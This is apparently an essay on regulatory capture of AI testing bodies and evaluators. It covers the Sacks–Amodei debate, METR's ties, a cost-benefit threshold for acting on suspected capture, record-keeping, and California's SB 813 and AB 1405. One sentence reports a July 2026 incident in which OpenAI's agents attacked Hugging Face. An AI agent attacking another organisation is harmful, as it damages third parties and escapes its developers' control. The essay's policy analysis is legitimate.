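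Ball argues more carefully than Sacks against a single government regulator for AI, on both practical and political-economy grounds. He draws on public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials and politicians pursue their own interests much as other people do. He argues that because the frontier keeps moving, a rule that covers only frontier models today would eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would therefore regulate companies rather than individual models.

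In Ball's plan, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Because developers would be the private bodies' customers, there is a serious danger that these bodies might compete by becoming more lenient. Ball recognizes this danger and includes safeguards against it. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting the same legal protection that Ball's plan offers.

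The two sides' positions on private testing are closer than their slogans. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepted that either a government agency or authorized private organizations could do the testing. The main difference is that he would make testing mandatory.

Amodei's preferred model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing leave the MCAS flight-control software out of the 737 MAX manual. This supports the prediction that an AI agency would defer to developers. But the regulator was too lenient, and having no regulator would not have put MCAS in the manual. The example is a better argument for giving an agency its own experts than for having no agency.

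Sacks is worried about delays from long queues, which even a regulator free of industry influence can cause. Kahn answers by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn concedes that restaurant chains find compliance easier than small restaurants do, but he points out that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and says the public is better off with food safety rules. A restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier AI company, so his example shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

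A critic who claims that companies would capture *any* future oversight body would need to know how often industries have captured comparable regulators, and nobody has a reliable figure. If capture is usually weak, as Carpenter and Moss believe, Congress should expect some industry influence and count it as a drawback, but the agency would usually still be worth having.

### Whether evaluators serve a movement

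Sacks and Erickson also accuse the independent evaluators, mainly METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Others connect it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people prioritize the dangers of AI.

Some ties between outside investigators and AI companies are real. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. METR says it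 takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and close-knit.

Erickson adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both investors in Anthropic, fund groups that campaign for AI safety. He doesn't show that either man influenced a METR finding. Both men could also have had motives other than profit, since someone who feared AI might invest in the company that seemed most careful and also fund campaigns to regulate it.

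Carpenter and Moss's definition refers only to the regulated industry, so read literally it doesn't cover a movement. But their reasoning applies to any organized group that steers a public body away from the public interest, whether a labor union, a church or a network of donors. An accuser can substitute that group for the industry and apply the same three-part test. A private evaluator with no public authority would not count as a captured regulator, but it could if Congress gave it a role in approving models.

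The public-interest baseline would be the hardest part to establish. A movement that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe may want the same thing as the public, so sharing that aim doesn't make an evaluator biased. The accuser would have to show that the evaluator overstated dangers or demanded precautions that would clearly do more harm than good. They would then need evidence of influence, such as a donor who made a grant conditional on an alarming conclusion.

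The accusation that METR serves the movement and the accusation that it serves Anthropic lead to different predictions. An evaluator with the movement's bias should overstate the danger of every company's models, while one biased toward Anthropic should be gentler on Anthropic than on its rivals. An investigator could hide the developers' names and give the same test results to METR and to a firm without ties to the movement, such as the defense contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for its clients. If METR's judgments were consistently harsher, the investigator could check which evaluator's warnings later proved accurate.

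Erickson's argument is stronger when he asks who hired the evaluator. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can pick an evaluator it expects to be sympathetic. Anthropic's own framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before taking certain jobs. None of these safeguards currently applies to an evaluator that Anthropic chooses itself.

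### Motives on both sides

Anthropic has an interest in rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. It also became a public company in November, and investors pay more for a business with fewer rivals. Sacks, as a venture capitalist, makes money when young companies grow, and lighter rules may help them do so. He has also served the administration whose voluntary approach he is defending. These interests don't make Amodei's warnings about AI or Sacks's warnings about Amodei false.

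Carpenter and Moss observe that people who casually allege capture often then demand that the government abolish the regulator, which may be what the industry wants. In the AI debate, the equivalent demand is that Congress never create an agency. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents Sacks's position as a challenge to large AI companies, but without an agency those companies would keep the final say over their own releases.

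Sacks offers an alternative to regulation. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove negligence. But the EU also has the AI Act, so it will be testing liability alongside regulation, not in place of it. Liability also works mainly after someone has been harmed, and a small developer might be unable to pay for a disaster.

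Both men could make their claims easier to believe by giving something up. Sacks could say how generous an exemption would have to be for him to drop his objection, and Amodei could let someone else choose Anthropic's evaluators before a law requires it.

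## How much proof each response needs, and the records that would supply it

Legislators usually have to decide what to do about a testing body before anyone has proved or disproved that companies captured it. Like anyone else judging the charge, they need more proof when a mistake would do more harm. A scholar who publishes a false diagnosis would mislead later researchers, while waiting a year for better documents does little harm. An inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside a government department, can open an inquiry on much weaker evidence, because an inquiry that finds nothing mostly wastes staff time. A legislator can choose responses that would do little harm if the charge were false, such as making the body disclose its meetings with companies, or responses that would do much more, such as closing it.

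### A rule for deciding when to act

Let p be the probability that companies have captured the body. Let c be the net cost of acting if they haven't, and h the net benefit of acting if they have, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains h with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (c + h) > c. The legislator should therefore act when

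p > c / (c + h)

Suppose a legislature is considering making a testing body publish logs of its contacts with companies. If companies haven't captured the body, the logs take up staff time and make some engineers less frank, for a net harm of 1. If they have, exposing their pressure brings a net benefit of 9. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when the probability of capture is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent.

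Replacing the body is riskier. If the charge is false, the country loses months of testing and many experienced staff, a net loss of 60. If it is true, the new body is worth 40 more than the old one. The threshold is 60/(60 + 40), or 60 percent.

At a 20 percent probability of capture, publishing the logs has an expected gain of 1, while replacing the body has an expected loss of 40. It makes sense to publish the logs first, partly because they might reveal an email with a likelihood ratio of ten, which would raise the probability to about 71 percent, enough to justify replacement.

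These costs and benefits are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. Someone who fears a catastrophe might raise the benefit of replacing a captured body from 40 to 240, which would lower the threshold to 20 percent. But if AI models are that dangerous, months without testing are more dangerous too. If the cost also rises sixfold, to 360, the threshold returns to 60 percent. A scholar who considers a false published diagnosis nine times as harmful as a missed one should wait for a probability above 90 percent before publishing one.

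In the US case, a rough estimate put the probability that companies were behind the publication pause at 12 percent. That is far too low to justify replacement but close to the threshold for publishing logs, though a single pause would not amount to capture in the strict sense. Publishing logs may be worthwhile even without capture, because they can help clear an honest body. If that benefit at least offsets the burden of publishing them, c is zero and publication is justified without any suspicion of capture.

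### When capture justifies replacing the body

The probability used has to be that of the specific problem the response would fix. Suppose replacement gains 80 if capture is strong but loses 20 if it is weak, because a weakly captured body still does useful work. If 60 percent of captured bodies are strongly captured, the average gain is 40, as in the example above. If only 10 percent are, the average is a loss of 10, and even certain proof of capture wouldn't justify replacement unless it also showed that the capture was strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

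In their formula, capture is strong when benefits (B) minus costs (K) and the loss from capture (C) fall below the required minimum (η):

B − K − C < η

With B = 100, K = 40 and η = 0, the cutoff is a loss of 60. Capture is weak at a loss of 30, which leaves a net benefit of 30, and strong at a loss of 70, which leaves the public worse off by 10. The cutoff depends on the regulation's original value. If B were 45, a loss of 6 would be enough for strong capture, even though the companies had changed very little.

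Moss and Carpenter define C to include added costs as well as lost benefits, so it should cover the harm from false reassurance. Suppose a captured body drops its best test of whether a model can break into computer networks, and the public loses 30 in benefits. If hospitals then skip their own checks because the body has called the model safe, and the resulting break-ins do another 40 in harm, C is 70. Dropping the test would be strong capture if many people trusted the body, but weak capture if nobody did.

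An accuser can easily exaggerate false reassurance by imagining somebody who relied on a report. An investigator should ask hospitals and government buyers which checks, if any, they stopped making and why. If none of them changed what they did, this part of C should be zero.

Strong capture does not always call for deregulation. Repealing a rule ends the harm if the rule's main effect is to keep out competitors, but if companies have weakened a body's tests, abolishing the body still leaves the public without the tests it needed. In the example with a loss of 70, abolition would improve the result from −10 to 0. A new body that was still weakly captured, with a loss of 30, would raise the result to 30, so replacement would be better than abolition as long as the change itself caused a loss of less than 30.

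Moss and Carpenter give two examples of starting over: the breakup of the Minerals Management Service, and France's replacement of its drug regulator after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug linked to heart damage. Carrigan's evidence that voters and legislators shaped the drilling agency complicates the American example, because a new agency under the same political pressure might behave the same way.

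The cause of the problem also affects which reform will work. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that splitting oversight among several regulators makes secret deals with industry harder, since no single regulator has all the information. But if a body defers to companies because it lacks expertise, as in McCarty's model, splitting it would spread its few experts more thinly and make it more dependent on those companies. A legislator would therefore need evidence of secret deals before choosing to split a body. Kwak's suggestion of appointing an internal "devil's advocate" to argue against the prevailing view needs much less proof, because it costs little and could help in either case.

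### Records a testing body should keep

An investigator can rarely reconstruct a decision that nobody recorded, and in the US case the most important documents are still private. The table lists six kinds of record that would make a diagnosis possible, and people who could inspect the parts an oversight body can't publish.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Secrecy problem | Who could inspect it in confidence |
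|---|---|---|---|
| Test plans fixed in advance | The baseline, and any shift away from it | Developers could train models to pass tests they have seen | Technical experts with security clearances and no ties to developers |
| Logs of company contacts | Industry action and intent | Entries may reveal unreleased products | An inspector general or congressional committee staff |
| Draft and final findings | A shift, and whose comments preceded it | Drafts may explain how to carry out an attack | A cleared reviewer from outside the body |
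| Staff dissents | Whether the body's own scientists thought a change was justified | Dissenters may face retaliation, and details may be classified | An inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress |
| Recusals and later jobs | A possible motive or channel of influence | Staff have a right to some privacy | Government ethics officials |
| Reasons for changed thresholds | A shift, and possible explanations other than capture | Details may show attackers what the tests miss | A cleared technical panel |

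A body can prove that it fixed a test plan in advance without making the plan public. Before testing begins, it can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the plan's file. An inspector who later sees the plan in confidence can recompute the code and confirm that it matches, because changing even one word would produce a different code. This doesn't stop a body from writing a vague or easy plan, so the inspector should also judge the plan's quality.

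Contact logs are useful only if they include what each company asked for. They should also cover requests made through trade associations or politicians, or companies will use those routes instead. *CARES Act* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a case where a log would have helped. In February 2021, officials from the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) met teachers' unions about reopening schools. One union then suggested wording that appeared in the CDC's guidance. The CDC's director later testified that the agency had consulted more than 50 groups. If the CDC had published those groups' requests with the guidance, readers could have judged whether the union got special treatment.

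Oversight bodies also need written rules about who may see and edit drafts. For years, the CDC showed outsiders only the titles of upcoming articles in its weekly public health report, but it had never put this practice in writing. In May 2020 it began sharing summaries and full drafts more widely, including with political appointees, and one appointee requested edits through the end of the year. Experts told GAO that a written policy would have given CDC officials a rule to cite when an outsider tried to influence the publication. An AI testing body's drafts should show who asked for each change and who approved it.

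A body that has to redact part of a report can follow the rule in California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. AI evaluators designated by the state may redact the documents they submit, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must also keep the full version for five years. An inspector could then check whether a passage removed for "national security" described an attack technique or only an embarrassing score.

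A list of later jobs can be very simple. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, notes beside the contributors' names that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, at OpenAI. Readers can use these notes to check for bias toward either company, though the notes don't show that either man favored his future employer. A testing body could publish the same information about evaluators who leave.

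An inspector general is a poor choice to conduct a confidential inspection into pressure from the White House, because the president can remove inspectors general. Congressional staff or GAO would be more independent, although they may find it harder to get the documents.

### Carpenter's capture index

In a 2016 essay for The Regulatory Review's series *Rooting Out Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter proposed an executive order that would set clear criteria for measuring capture. He suggested that reviewers could judge agencies' decisions against a widely accepted capture "index". Officials already respond when reviewers check their work for fair procedure or for costs and benefits, so they might also think harder about industry influence if someone measured it.

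The essay doesn't specify what the index would contain. For an AI testing body, the obvious candidates are signs of weaker testing, such as less access and dropped tests. Such an index would measure a change in testing but not its cause, so a low score could justify an inquiry but not a diagnosis of capture.

A body that knew the formula could also improve its score without improving its work. It could plan fewer tests if the index rewarded running every planned test, or publish trivial reports quickly if the index rewarded prompt publication. An average can hide a serious failure. A body that scored 9 out of 10 on nine items and zero on the tenth would average 8.1, even if the zero was for dropping its only pathogen test at a developer's request. Publishing the separate scores would make such a failure harder to hide, and reviewers could change some of the items each year without notice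 to make the index harder to game.

Carpenter recognizes that qualified, unbiased auditors would be hard to find. He thinks courts are poorly suited to the job, and that most economists and statisticians lack the broad training it requires. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed using inspectors general, who have the power to investigate, but Carpenter worries that they are too busy. Universities take money from both companies and governments.

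The shortage is probably worse in AI, because many people who understand the most capable models work for developers, used to, or may want to. As one solution, an inspector general's staff could collect the documents and outside scientists could judge whether a dropped test mattered. Whoever chose the scientists could still influence the result, so drawing them at random from a list of qualified people would be safer. Another weakness is that a president who controlled the testing body could also rewrite an index created by executive order.

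### What GAO learned from health agencies

An absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For its report *Scientific Integrity* (2022), GAO asked four health agencies, including the CDC and the FDA, for internal allegations of political interference in science. The agencies identified none from 2010 through 2021, but none of them had a procedure that defined such interference or explained how to report it.

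GAO then interviewed 16 employees at three of the agencies and opened a confidential hotline. Employees at all three described incidents they saw as interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation or didn't know how to report them, and others assumed their leaders already knew. A few thought the interference had altered or suppressed scientific findings. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said they had no procedure because the agency had experienced no interference, but an NIH employee told GAO about a possible case.

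GAO did not verify these accounts, and they concern politicians, not companies. They are still relevant to AI because staff might, for the same reasons, keep quiet about pressure from a developer. Political control is also the best-supported explanation for recent changes at the US center. If a testing body has reportedly received no complaints, an investigator should first ask whether its staff had a safe way to make one.

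By March 2025 the agencies had fully carried out three of GAO's seven recommendations and partly addressed the other four, according to GAO. The health department had launched optional training on scientific integrity two months earlier. By March, 131 employees at the CDC, 120 at the FDA and 175 at NIH had taken it, along with seven at the agency that prepares for health emergencies, which had about 1,900 full-time staff in 2023. Two months is a short time, but such low uptake suggests that optional training will miss most of the people who need it.

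In 2023, a panel of 11 experts convened by GAO also recommended that agencies document how they make decisions, let scientists record disagreements in writing, and tell the public when a political official stops or delays a normal process. They thought procedures would probably protect science better than relying on individuals to speak up. Some warned that disclosure can slow decisions and make officials less candid. GAO did not assess how well any of these safeguards would work.

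An official could evade most of these record-keeping requirements by giving instructions orally. Managers could define interference so narrowly that almost nothing counted, or accept every written dissent and ignore them all. An evaluator who hoped to work for a developer could also help it by filing a dissent against each harsh finding about it. A body should therefore require a written answer to every dissent and let an outside reviewer read a sample of the dissents and answers. The reviewer could then see whether managers upheld weak objections that suited developers and rejected stronger ones that didn't.

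### Accrediting and paying evaluators

A government can also have independent evaluators check its testing body's work, but these evaluators may depend on AI companies even more than the body does. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says they audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Several proposals try to make evaluators more independent by controlling who qualifies, who pays them and who chooses them.

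SB 813 focuses on who qualifies as a verifier. It requires a California agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay such an organization, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one.

This rule prevents the most direct kind of payment for a good report, but the developer can still decide whom to hire next year. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from one developer has a reason to be lenient even if its contract never mentions the findings. The law makes some audits relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, which gives developers another reason to seek a lenient evaluator. Because evaluators must report changes in their funding each year, the agency could check whether the ones that write harsh reports tend to lose clients.

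A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered auditors from doing certain compliance audits from 2029. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in 2025, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version, as summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job with the company the next day. This matters because auditors may favor a future employer, as the patent examiners did. The bill's drafts show that the legislature shortened the ban, but not who asked for the change.

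Industry can also slow accreditation by objecting to each way of setting standards. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, partly because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. The Chamber also opposed an early version of the SB 813 bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write such standards, arguing that seven people couldn't have enough expertise. Both objections may be sound, and the Chamber suggested that established standards organizations were better suited to the work. The final law drops the commission and directs the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but they could recommend tests that their own models already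 pass.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could no longer choose a sympathetic auditor, which would remove the main weakness of SB 813. But paying the fee would be optional. If five developers each supplied a fifth of the money, one that disliked an audit could leave and cut the budget by 20 percent. Requiring developers to commit for several years would weaken that threat.

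According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies less independent of politics. A federal clearinghouse would probably face the same problem. A president who wanted to protect or punish a developer could pressure the officials who assign its auditor. Assigning auditors by public lottery would leave those officials with less to decide.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US testing center license evaluators and would require the largest developers to hire one twice a year, so they couldn't opt out of audits. But a company that influenced the center could affect every evaluator in the country through the licensing rules. Strict rules could also protect large auditing firms from competition by small nonprofits that can't afford the paperwork.

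Licensing officials could test evaluators by occasionally giving them a model with known flaws and counting how many they find. If an evaluator found eight of ten flaws when it didn't know who had made the model, but reported only three when it believed the model came from its largest client, officials would have reason to suspect favoritism. They would have to disguise the test models well, because an evaluator that recognized one could be strict only for the test.
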